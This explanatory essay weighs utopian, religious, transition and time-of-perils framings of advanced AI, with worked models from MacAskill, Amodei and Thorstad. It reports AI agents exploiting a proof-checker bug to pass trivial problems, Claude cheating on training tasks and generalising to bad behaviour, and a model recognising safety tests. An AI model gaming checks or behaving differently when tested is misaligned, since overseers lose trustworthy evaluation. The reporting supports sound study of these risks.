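The apocalyptic pattern fits Amodei less well than it fits Kurzweil. Amodei thinks uploading is possible in principle but unlikely within the 5 to 10 years he considers, and he warns against describing technological goals in religious terms. In 2026 he also rejected prophecies of both doom and salvation. Yet he too hopes that people now alive might live as long as they want, and he ends by calling his vision "a thing of transcendent beauty".

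### Measuring faith in technology

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to measure how far industry leaders trust technology to solve social problems. From a list of 19 leading executives and investors, Pérez-Urbina selected the seven who had written most substantially about AI and society, then took two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025. The texts include all three of these utopian works.

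Pérez-Urbina labeled individual sentences. Some labels marked strong faith in technology, such as a promise of a utopian future or a claim that technology drives progress. Others marked doubt, such as admitting a risk or proposing a solution that is not mainly technological. Each label counted for one or two points per thousand words, and two scores followed:

Adherence = points for faith − points for doubt

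Balance = the smaller of the two totals ÷ their sum

In Pérez-Urbina's example, a text has 10 points for faith and 5 for doubt. Its adherence is 5, so it leans toward faith in technology. Its balance is 5/15, or about 0.33, where 0.5 would be perfectly balanced.

Ten of the 14 texts combined promises of utopia with claims that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13, the writer acknowledged risks but then justified them, played them down or proposed more technology as the answer. Andreessen acknowledged no risks in his manifesto. Five of the seven authors showed more faith in their later text. The executives still varied widely, and Pérez-Urbina classed the optimism in Amodei's essay as "benign" because Amodei tempers his hopes with doubts and with solutions that don't depend on technology.

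The differences between texts are more reliable than the trend over time. Two texts per author are too few to show that anyone's beliefs changed, as Pérez-Urbina recognizes. Amodei's earlier text was a speech to a safety summit and his later one was an essay about AI's benefits, so the change of subject could explain the change in score. The paper also does not report that a second person labeled the sentences to check whether the judgments agreed.

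A more basic limit is that the scores measure how people write, not whether they are right. The prediction "AI will cure most cancers" gets the same score whether or not it comes true.

### The TESCREAL critique

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a harsher explanation of such hopes. They argue that the race to build AGI grew out of seven overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these movements aim to enhance human beings or spread intelligence through space. Others focus on reasoning well, doing the most good with limited resources, or protecting people in the distant future.

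Gebru and Torres trace the movements back to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements inherited eugenic attitudes, such as ranking people by intelligence. They also argue that members of the movements neglect the harm AI does to marginalized groups now because they expect a future utopia.

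In the practical part of their paper, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system properly only if they know what it is for. They say nobody can list everything an AGI should and should not do, so nobody can show that it is safe. They want developers to build systems with narrow, well-defined tasks instead. This argument is much stronger than the historical one, and it would hold even if none of the seven movements were connected to eugenics.

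One objection to the TESCREAL label is that it groups together people who want opposite things. Andreessen treats concern about existential risk as an enemy idea, while Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Membership in the "bundle" is therefore a poor guide to the policies a person supports. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), complain that the label treats loose connections between people as evidence of a shared plan. Gebru and Torres could answer that rival groups can share assumptions, such as the belief that superintelligence would bring utopia if it went well.

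Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, raises a different objection in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (August 2026). She argues that early twentieth-century eugenics was ordinary science, not a perversion of it, and that it left traces in so many fields that a historical link to it does not discredit anything in particular. Statistics, for example, developed alongside eugenics, and researchers still use it to test medicines.

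Readers can still learn from history what to look for. Andreessen writes that smart people and societies do better on "virtually every metric". Readers can ask whether this is true, and whether he thinks it makes such people more valuable, without knowing who influenced him.

### How a new age begins

Torres also describes belief in the coming age of AI as a "secular religion" that gives atheists the meaning they once found in Christianity. Van Geuns accepts the phrase but rejects its use as an accusation. She thinks it shows where people are declaring that a new age has begun, and she studies how they do it.

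In her account, people who announce a new age must describe the present as preparing for it and giving way to it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", did this in 1904 when he said that eugenics should become a religious doctrine of the future. He treated religion as the authority that science would now replace, and so claimed the same authority for science. Altman similarly thanks earlier generations for building the "scaffolding" of progress, which treats their society as a support for something else.

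The handover to AI is also material. Companies train models on centuries of human writing and drawing, then sell access to those models by subscription, which Van Geuns calls a "startlingly literal transfer of ownership". This is her most useful observation because it connects a way of talking about history with a practical dispute over who should profit from human writing.

She goes too far when she writes that these men are sure there is nothing to lose. Amodei opens his essay by saying he thinks and talks a lot about AI's risks. Her approach also leaves open whether a new age really is beginning, since people who declare one can be right, as nineteenth-century writers were when they announced an age of steam.

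### Progress and salvation

In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress came from religion, tracing it backward from nineteenth-century thinkers to the Bible. Ancient Greek historians, he thought, saw human affairs as moving in cycles, while Jews and Christians believed that history as a whole moves toward a goal. In the twelfth century, the monk Joachim of Fiore placed that goal within history by predicting a coming age of the Holy Spirit on Earth. Modern thinkers such as Marx still believed that history had a goal, but replaced God's plan with human effort or economic laws. In Löwith's view, this left them with a hope they could not justify, because only faith in God had supported it.

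Another German philosopher, Hans Blumenberg, replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that a resemblance between two ideas does not prove that one came from the other. He argued that Löwith would have to identify something that passed from the first to the second. In Christian prophecy, God breaks into history from outside, whereas believers in progress expect a process they can already observe to continue. Blumenberg traced their idea to astronomy, where each generation could improve on earlier observations, and to a seventeenth-century dispute over whether modern writers could surpass the ancients.

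Blumenberg still had to explain why talk of progress so often sounds religious. He argued that Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole means, and that many kept asking after they stopped accepting the Christian answer. They then stretched a modest idea about the growth of knowledge until it seemed to answer the question. He called this process "reoccupation".

Both accounts fit some writing about AI. Amodei's forecast for biology is progress in Blumenberg's sense, because he starts from known discoveries and asks how much faster scientists could make more of them. Kurzweil is a good example of reoccupation, because he extends a trend in computer chips back to the Big Bang and forward to the awakening of the universe, and so turns an engineering forecast into an account of what the universe is for. Löwith's theory better explains the idea of resurrecting the dead, which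 no one would get from a trend in computing unless they already hoped for it.

If Löwith is right, people who no longer believe in God have no grounds for expecting history to turn out well. On Blumenberg's view, they can keep forecasts that rest on evidence and need only give up the claim that these forecasts reveal the purpose of history.

The Catholic Church rejects worldly versions of salvation on religious grounds. Its Catechism condemns the claim that people can fulfill the hope of a messiah within history, and a Vatican document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), warns that substituting a human creation for God is idolatry. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

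### From resemblance to truth

A prediction can resemble a salvation story and still come true. In 1801 the physician Edward Jenner predicted that vaccination would annihilate smallpox. His story had a terrible affliction, a new discovery and a future free from suffering, and the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The religious parallels therefore do not justify Thelot's conclusion that warnings about AI should matter less to policymakers and are more interesting as signs of ancient anxieties.

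A prediction's resemblance to a religious story can be weak evidence against it if false predictions are more likely to have that resemblance. Suppose 80 percent of false predictions of radical change resemble religious stories, because people invent endings that appeal to them, and 60 percent of true ones do too, because any enormous change involves an old world and a new one. Someone who gave a prediction a 10 percent chance of being true should then lower it to about 8 percent after noticing the resemblance. These percentages are invented. The actual size of the effect depends on how much more common the resemblance is among false predictions, which nobody has measured.

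Thelot also cites a list of more than 200 dates that people have set for the end of the world. A simple statistical rule, which adds one success and one failure to the record before taking the average, gives the next prediction about a 1 in 200 chance of being right. That is a good reason to ignore another date calculated from scripture, but a much weaker reason to ignore a forecast based on how machines learn, which people can check against experiments. The list is also biased, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of human extinction.

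The parallels are more useful for finding errors in reasoning. Someone who hopes to escape death may accept weak arguments that this will soon be possible, and someone already convinced of an outcome may skip the steps needed to reach it. Andreessen, for example, goes from cheap goods to good lives for everyone without addressing wages. Pessimists can make similar mistakes, such as treating every failure of an AI system as a sign of coming disaster and every success as deception.

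In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found no evidence for the common criticism that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Many forecasters, whatever their age, put the date 15 to 25 years in the future.

Commercial interest also explains much of the optimism without reference to religion. Andreessen's firm profits if AI companies do well, and Altman and Amodei run two of the largest. Amodei acknowledges that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits. But a financial motive doesn't prove a prediction false any more than a religious one does. Biologists can check Amodei's claim that AI can speed up biology tenfold without knowing his motives, because it depends on how long experiments take and how many of them researchers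 can run at once.

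## AI as a period of transition

People who make promises or warnings about AI tend to compare the world before it with the world after it, and say little about the years in between. The transition framing focuses on those years. It treats the change as a sequence of events that takes time and includes tasks people have to finish along the way.

The order in which AI makes new technologies possible can matter a great deal. Suppose AI will eventually make it easy both to design a deadly virus and to stop one from spreading. Millions of people could die if the virus comes before the defense, but it may do little harm if the defense is ready first, even though both inventions eventually exist in either case.

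### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), sets out the transition framing in detail. MacAskill, a philosopher, and Moorhouse both work at Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They think AI that can replace human researchers could bring a century of technological progress within a few years, so they expect people to face many decisions, besides how to align AI, that would be hard to undo. They therefore reject the view that everything depends on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. On that view, humanity loses control for good if alignment fails, and AI solves every other problem if alignment succeeds.

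The forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts with research effort, the total thinking that people and machines put into research. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. When the paper came out, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling roughly tenfold each year, and the computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year. Once AI research effort matched human research effort, it would soon far exceed it.

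Progress would grow more slowly than effort, because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work, and because the easiest discoveries tend to come first. With S for research effort, A for the level of technology and α for a constant, the model is

growth rate of A = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

If research effort (S) grows by 4 percent a year, A grows by 1.25 percent. For a century of progress in a decade, A must grow ten times as fast, or 12.5 percent a year. Effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It must then grow by 40 percent a year to keep up as discoveries get harder, which is another 29-fold increase over the decade and about 620-fold in total.

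AI could supply far more than that. In the paper's conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In the model, this growth produces more than 300 years of progress.

Research also needs laboratories, materials and time for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse adjust for this by giving physical inputs a 30 percent share in research. If those inputs don't grow, thinking has to increase about 7,400-fold, still much less than ten-million-fold. But this version assumes enough extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. They also mention a harsher model, credited to Phil Trammell, in which each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold increase then raises growth from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year, but only by the end of the decade. If effort rises at a steady rate, growth averages about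 10.6 percent, and ten years bring roughly 70 years of progress. Even this estimate leaves out the rising difficulty of new discoveries.

Seventy years of progress in ten would still transform the world. A bigger problem is that the headline figure is an average. Mathematics and computer science would probably speed up much more than drug development or particle physics. A decade with a century of new mathematics and 15 years of new medicine would be very different from the reverse, and many of the dangers in the paper depend on particular technologies.

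### Less time to decide

To show what such speed would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The United States starts the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war for 13 days in 1962, lasts little more than a day:

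13 days × 24 hours ÷ 10 = 31.2 hours

Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

If thinking, talking and traveling also sped up tenfold, nobody would notice the difference. The danger comes from things that stay slow. In 1962, Khrushchev's first offer to end the Cuban Missile Crisis took about 12 hours to arrive and decode. If the crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted about 31 hours, and that delay would have taken up more than a third of it. The paper compares the situation to living through a century of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

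Faster invention wouldn't necessarily shorten each crisis. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days partly because Soviet ships needed days to cross the Atlantic, and better computers would not have made them faster. Compressing it into 31 hours would require faster weapons, or governments that let machines make more of the decisions. It is safer to predict that crises would come closer together, with less time to learn from each one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, almost 23 years after Hiroshima. If events had moved ten times as fast, governments would have had a little over two years to negotiate it.

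### Which problems can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important developments of this period "grand challenges". A development qualifies if how people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent of the difference between immediate extinction and an ideal civilization, which is a fairly low bar. They list the challenges under ten headings and sort most of these by whether people could leave them to an aligned superintelligence.

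| Challenge | Example | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with the wrong goals seize control | No, it may come before reliable help |
| Destructive technologies | Engineered diseases, swarms of insect-sized drones | Mostly no, but nanotechnology probably can |
| Concentration of power | A leader replaces soldiers and officials with loyal machines | No, it may come early |
| Lock-in of values | A regime stores its ideology in AI that never changes its mind | Partly; tools that reshape people's preferences probably come late |
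| AI agents and digital minds | Lawmakers must decide whether AI systems have rights | No, early laws may last |
| Space | One country takes most of the resources beyond Earth | No, early agreements may last |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that neglect safety pull ahead | No, chances to restrain them may disappear |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI persuades people of falsehoods, or people stop trusting good advice | No, it may come early |
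| Abundance | AI creates enormous wealth, but few people share it | No clear verdict |
| Unknown problems | New discoveries overturn existing plans | No clear verdict |

There is a strong case for leaving some work until AI is more capable. Someone who spends the next few years searching for drugs by hand may find less than AI later finds in a week. But work on a problem can't wait if the problem will arise before trustworthy help is available. For example, a leader could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and the superintelligence that came later would then work for that leader.

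Other problems arrive late but need early action. In 2025, the paper expected countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. Politicians and executives also hold office for years, so those in charge when the problems arrive may have been chosen long before.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning, and each values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share. Without a deal, the winner takes everything, so each country's expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5. If they agree that the winner will give the loser 20 percent, each country's expected value rises to 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2, or about 0.67, so both prefer the deal. But a country that puts its chance of winning above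 about 81 percent would expect to do better without the deal. Overconfidence could rule out an agreement well before anyone builds superintelligence. The agreement also depends on the winner keeping its promise when nobody could force it to.

Early work can also change who gets help from superintelligent AI. In 2025, American and British officials who worked on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. If that continues, they could have worse advice during a crisis than the people who caused it.

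The test for what can wait depends on people being able to tell when a superintelligence is aligned. If they hand the remaining problems to one that only seems aligned, they could lose control. Acting early is also risky, because lawmakers know less about a technology before it exists, and a bad rule for space could last as long as a good one. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly answer this by suggesting rules that take effect only under stated conditions, such as when the space economy reaches 1 percent of Earth's.

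### How long the passage could last

How much can wait also depends on the time between AI that causes serious problems and AI that can help solve them. Genewein and colleagues examine the technical side of that gap. They assume that developers will solve alignment well enough, so their subject is how quickly AI could improve, whatever the dangers. They describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could run in parallel:

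- Developers could keep adding computing power and data. This is the only route for which forecasters have past trends to extend.
- Researchers could invent a fundamentally new method, which is almost impossible to predict.
- Large groups of human-level systems could divide up work and together outperform any human organization, even if no single system became smarter than a person.
- AI could improve AI, and the gains could either explode or fade away.

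Seven bottlenecks could slow progress along these routes.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What could counteract it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good training material | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Investment, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Current methods | Large neural networks turn out to be insufficient | New methods |
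| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning directly from the world, or very large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure superhuman ability well enough to improve it | AI that helps to create tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead governments to limit AI | Rivalry between countries |

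Nobody yet knows how serious any of these obstacles are. Growth in computing power could offset the increasing difficulty of research, for example. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines more spending, better chips and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, companies could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months.

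The abstraction barrier could hold AI back for much longer. According to the report, a model that has learned only from science from before Newton would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity. If AI has to test new concepts in the physical world, it can progress only as fast as experiments do. AI's record in mathematics is mixed evidence for the barrier. AI has found faster ways to multiply matrices, so it can clearly do more than repeat known solutions, but people had already defined that problem using their own concepts.

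The evaluation problem has already appeared in experiments. In one that the report describes, a test of research ability became partly a test of how well a group of AI agents governed itself. The agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The experimenters thought the objectors could have contained it if they had been able to punish cheats or call in a human.

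Some change would continue even if the best models stopped improving. If computing costs fall by three-quarters each year, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1,000 in ten years. Abilities that only a few companies can afford now would keep spreading through the economy for a decade.

Genewein and colleagues think, with low confidence, that AI will either stall before human level or pass it fairly smoothly on the way to superintelligence. They say the possibility of superintelligence within a decade or two is hard to dismiss. If the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence is short, people will get superintelligent help sooner, so more problems can wait for it, but they will have less time to solve the ones that can't.

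### Amodei's rite of passage

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), calls the coming years a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". His title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves.

He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people appear in one country around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would have five worries:

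1. The newcomers might have goals of their own and try to take over.
2. Terrorists might use them to cause destruction on a huge scale.
3. A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
4. Even if they were peaceful, they might put masses of people out of work and concentrate wealth.
5. The speed of change might destabilize society in ways nobody foresaw.

On the first worry, he rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power. He thinks it wrongly assumes that AI pursues a single goal, whereas models learn many humanlike characters from human writing. But he also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude cheated on its training tasks after being told not to, then began to behave badly in other ways, as if it had decided that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling it that cheating was allowed. The case supports the transition framing, because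 people noticed a failure in a weaker system and fixed it. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some safety tests as tests, so later failures may be harder to notice.

The remedies also conflict. Careful development takes time, which could let authoritarian countries get ahead. Tools that protect democracies from those countries could help a government oppress its own citizens, and so could the surveillance needed to stop terrorists from making biological weapons.

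Amodei thinks that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company stopped, others would soon build it. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because AI is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement to stop. He therefore wants to deny those countries advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would give democracies a few years, which they could spend developing AI more carefully.

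This proposal weakens his argument. If chip controls can hold back a determined country for years, powerful AI depends on scarce equipment that governments can track, and similar controls could help enforce an agreement to slow down. He could reply that withholding chips from a rival is much easier than getting both sides to accept inspections, which is a good reason to expect a difficult negotiation but doesn't show that it must fail. He also calls the belief that doom is inevitable self-fulfilling. The belief that rivals will build AI anyway can be self-fulfilling too, because it gives every company a reason to hurry.

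He calls thinking about risk "quasi-religious" when people treat disaster as certain, use language that sounds like religion or science fiction, and demand extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thinks people who think this way became too prominent in 2023 and 2024 and caused a backlash. He would rather start with limited laws, such as requiring companies to disclose how they test their models, and make them stricter if evidence of danger grows. This is sensible if the evidence arrives before the danger does, but he also thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away, and strict laws can take longer than that to pass. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that anyone who waits for certainty about an intelligence explosion will be too late to prepare for it.

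His own essay presents AI as the "final challenge" for a species and says that survival depends on "our spirit and our soul". This language makes the transition sound like an ordeal humanity must undergo, though it doesn't weaken his evidence.

### What adolescence assumes

The phrase "rite of passage" comes from the ethnographer Arnold van Gennep. In *The Rites of Passage* (1909), he argued that ceremonies that mark a change of status, such as initiations, weddings and funerals, tend to have three stages. In separation, a person leaves an old position. In transition, the person belongs to neither the old position nor the new one, and often lives apart under special rules. In incorporation, the community accepts the person in the new position. A boy might leave his mother's house, spend weeks in the forest learning from older men, and return as an adult with a new name.

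The first two stages of a rite of passage fit AI fairly well. Humanity leaves a world in which people do all the difficult thinking and enters a period with few settled rules. Incorporation, the third stage, fits badly because in an initiation the community already knows what adults are like, and people who have been through the rite decide who has passed. Humanity has no such elders, which is why the astronomer in *Contact* wants to ask the aliens how they survived their own technological adolescence.

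Adolescence is a misleading comparison in other ways too. Most teenagers gain judgment as they grow stronger, but a civilization can improve its technology without becoming wiser. Nearly all teenagers survive, whereas there are no records of other civilizations going through the same transition from which to calculate humanity's odds. The metaphor also assumes that the adult is the same person as the adolescent, but if AI ends up making the important decisions, humanity may not have matured at all.

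The end of the transition would also be hard to recognize. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a world with few diseases and rapid growth, but a civilization could achieve both and still be at risk of destroying itself through a single mistake. Believers in a "time of perils" would look for a lasting fall in the risk of catastrophe, but people can't observe that risk directly.

Some of the five dangers also seem likely to outlast the transition. Amodei argues that democracy depends partly on the economy needing ordinary people. If AI does their work, they won't get that leverage back when the upheaval is over. And if AI can teach anyone to make a deadly virus, society will have to guard against that misuse for as long as such AI exists.

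### Viatopia

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) proposes planning for a viatopia, an intermediate stage from which society is "on track" to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody can yet describe that future. Similarly, a teenager who has no idea what to do in life can still see that a good education will help.

He contrasts this with utopianism, which designs an ideal society and then aims for it. Many past utopias, including Plato's, now look like nightmares, and he expects today's to look just as bad to later generations. He also thinks that solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which Popper called piecemeal engineering, isn't enough. In his view, that approach can't settle whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

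This objection is a little unfair to Popper, who advised reformers to fight the greatest evils first, which is a way of setting priorities. A better objection is that piecemeal engineering depends on reformers trying something small, seeing what happens and correcting their mistakes. If ten years of change happen in one year, conditions may have changed before they see the results, and some mistakes may be impossible to correct.

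To describe a viatopia, MacAskill borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who listed goods that people want whatever else they want. The equivalents for a society include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions for choosing well, such as keeping many futures open and helping better arguments win over time.

One possible viatopia is the "long reflection", which William MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier proposed. Humanity would first make itself safe from disaster and then take its time to debate what the best society would be. A viatopia could also take other forms. For example, groups with different values might trade and experiment without ever agreeing on one answer.

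It is hard to tell whether a society has reached a viatopia, because being "on track" depends on which future is best and which path leads there, and people disagree about both. Richard Sutton, who thinks AI should succeed humanity, might say that a society preparing for this is on track, while many others would say it is heading for disaster. Rulers can also exploit a vague goal. In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party promised to largely build a communist society by 1980, which helped it justify one-party rule in the meantime.

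People who disagree about the best future can still agree that extinction and permanent dictatorship are off track. The idea is therefore more useful for ruling out bad plans than as the "north star" that Forethought's essay calls for.

There may also be no stable place to stop. Suppose that a society in viatopia has a yearly chance r of making a good decision about its future, a chance c of catastrophe, and a chance l that some group locks in a future too early. If all three are small and constant, the chance that the good decision comes first is about

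r ÷ (r + c + l)

With r at 1 percent, c at 0.1 percent and l at 0.4 percent, the society succeeds two times in three. If reflection takes ten times as long, so that r is 0.1 percent, the society succeeds only one time in six. A viatopia has to last longer than people need to make up their minds, but it doesn't have to be perfectly stable.

Competition makes an early lock-in more likely. While most people debate, a less patient group could take resources in space and become too powerful to stop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that competition can reward the least scrupulous, and that whoever settles another star system first may be able to keep it. An authority strong enough to prevent this might be able to lock in a future of its own, so supporters of viatopia would have to design one that couldn't.

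### A transition that may never end

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the start of an intelligence explosion might be marked by AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. They propose no comparable marker for the end of the transition. Without one, the word "transition" means little, since every period comes between an earlier one and a later one.

Demographers use the word "transition" more precisely. In the standard model of the demographic transition, death rates fall, birth rates follow, and population levels off once the two are about equal again. Even this transition did not end as the model predicted, because birth rates in many countries kept falling. The end of the industrial revolution is even harder to date. Electricity, cars and computers followed steam power, and societies never settled into a final industrial form.

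AI could follow the same course, with another invention overtaking each adjustment. Genewein and colleagues describe social change as political actions and reactions that push against each other until they reach "temporary equilibria". Change might stop if researchers ran out of useful discoveries, or if some group locked in the main features of society. Both possibilities are versions of the endpoint framing, so the idea of a transition to a permanently settled world depends on that framing.

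The anthropologist Victor Turner, who developed van Gennep's ideas, observed that the middle stage of a rite can itself become permanent. Monks, for example, may spend their whole lives apart from ordinary society, under rules like those that initiates follow for a few weeks. A society in constant upheaval from AI could also remain in transition permanently. Governments often justify emergency powers as temporary, but powers granted until the transition ends would never expire if the upheaval never ended.

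## AI as a danger to be passed once

In the threshold framing, the dangers of transition come to an end, whereas a society that stayed in transition forever would remain exposed to them. This view, which philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis, holds that existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, is high now but will fall to a very low level if people survive a limited period. If it is true, people alive today can affect far more than their own century, because a very long and safe future depends on getting through this one.

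### From Sagan to *The Precipice*

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined that on many planets life evolves, intelligence appears, and a species discovers laws of nature that let it save or take lives on an enormous scale. Some civilizations limit their use of this power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom.

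The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why the idea matters morally. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared a war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. In 2011 he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history" and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely over the next few centuries. He mostly asserted this. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill found only one argument for it, in a 2015 talk where Parfit said that a large asteroid could end human history as long as everyone lives on one planet.

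Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) dates the period of heightened risk from the invention of nuclear weapons, when human-made risks to survival first exceeded natural ones. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, with almost two-thirds of that risk coming from AI that has the wrong goals. He puts all natural risks over the next century at one in 10,000. These figures are Ord's judgments, since there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate.

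### Why AI could create the danger and also end it

People might have to survive the danger from AI only once, because a superintelligence with good goals might prevent engineered diseases, wars and the construction of hostile AI for as long as it lasted. Nuclear weapons can also destroy a civilization, but they can't make it safe, so a country that avoids nuclear war this year faces the same danger next year. In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that dealing with such a machine is probably "the last challenge we will ever face", whether people succeed or fail.

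*Extinction risk and longtermism* (Rendall, 2024) distinguishes state risks from transition risks. Nuclear war is a state risk, which builds up as long as the weapons exist. Superintelligence may be a transition risk, which people face once, when it arrives. Superintelligence may also be impossible, in which case it was never a danger.

AI is a one-time risk only if something stops people from taking it again. Suppose developers release a new generation of superintelligent systems every year, and each generation has a 1 percent chance of seizing control. The chance that at least one does so within a century is about 63 percent. To pass the danger only once, people would need either an alignment method that kept working on stronger systems or an authority that prevented new attempts.

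### Thorstad's challenge

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the seemingly obvious claim that the more dangerous this century is, the more it matters to make it safer. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) starts with a simple model taken from Ord. In this model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing valuable happens after extinction.

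The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent, but 999 such centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f but doesn't affect later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival brings the value of this century, v, plus the future after it, v(1 − r)/r, and these add up to v/r. So the policy adds

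f × r × v/r = f × v

The gain from a given proportional cut in risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20 percent, a 10 percent cut raises the chance of survival from 80 to 82 percent. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v, or 0.1v, where v is the value of one century. If the risk is 2 percent, survival is worth 50 centuries, but the same cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is again 0.1v. When the risk is higher, the policy is more likely to save humanity, but humanity is also likely to survive for less time afterward.

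A tenth of a century's value is still a lot. Raising the chance of survival by two percentage points would save, on average, about 166 million of the people now alive. Thorstad accepts that work to reduce the risk could be very valuable, but denies that it is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty.

Some more generous assumptions raise the policy's value less than one might expect. If the policy also cut the risk by 10 percent in every future century, it would be worth five-ninths of a century. If it cut only this century's risk by 10 percent, but each century's value grew steadily, so that the tenth was worth ten times as much as the first, it would be worth half a century. But if AI suddenly made every later century a thousand times as valuable as this one, the same cut would be worth about 80 centuries, even if the risk stayed at 20 percent per century.

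The time of perils hypothesis has an even larger effect. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every later century. Survival is then worth 10,000 centuries, and the same policy adds 0.02 × 10,000, or 200 centuries. That is 2,000 times as much as before, and all the extra value comes from the later drop in risk, since the policy and the present danger are unchanged.

The drop in risk has to be large and come soon. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by 10 percent if the risk stays at 20 percent per century until the dangerous period ends.

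| Risk per century afterward | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent daily risk of death, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on protection, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

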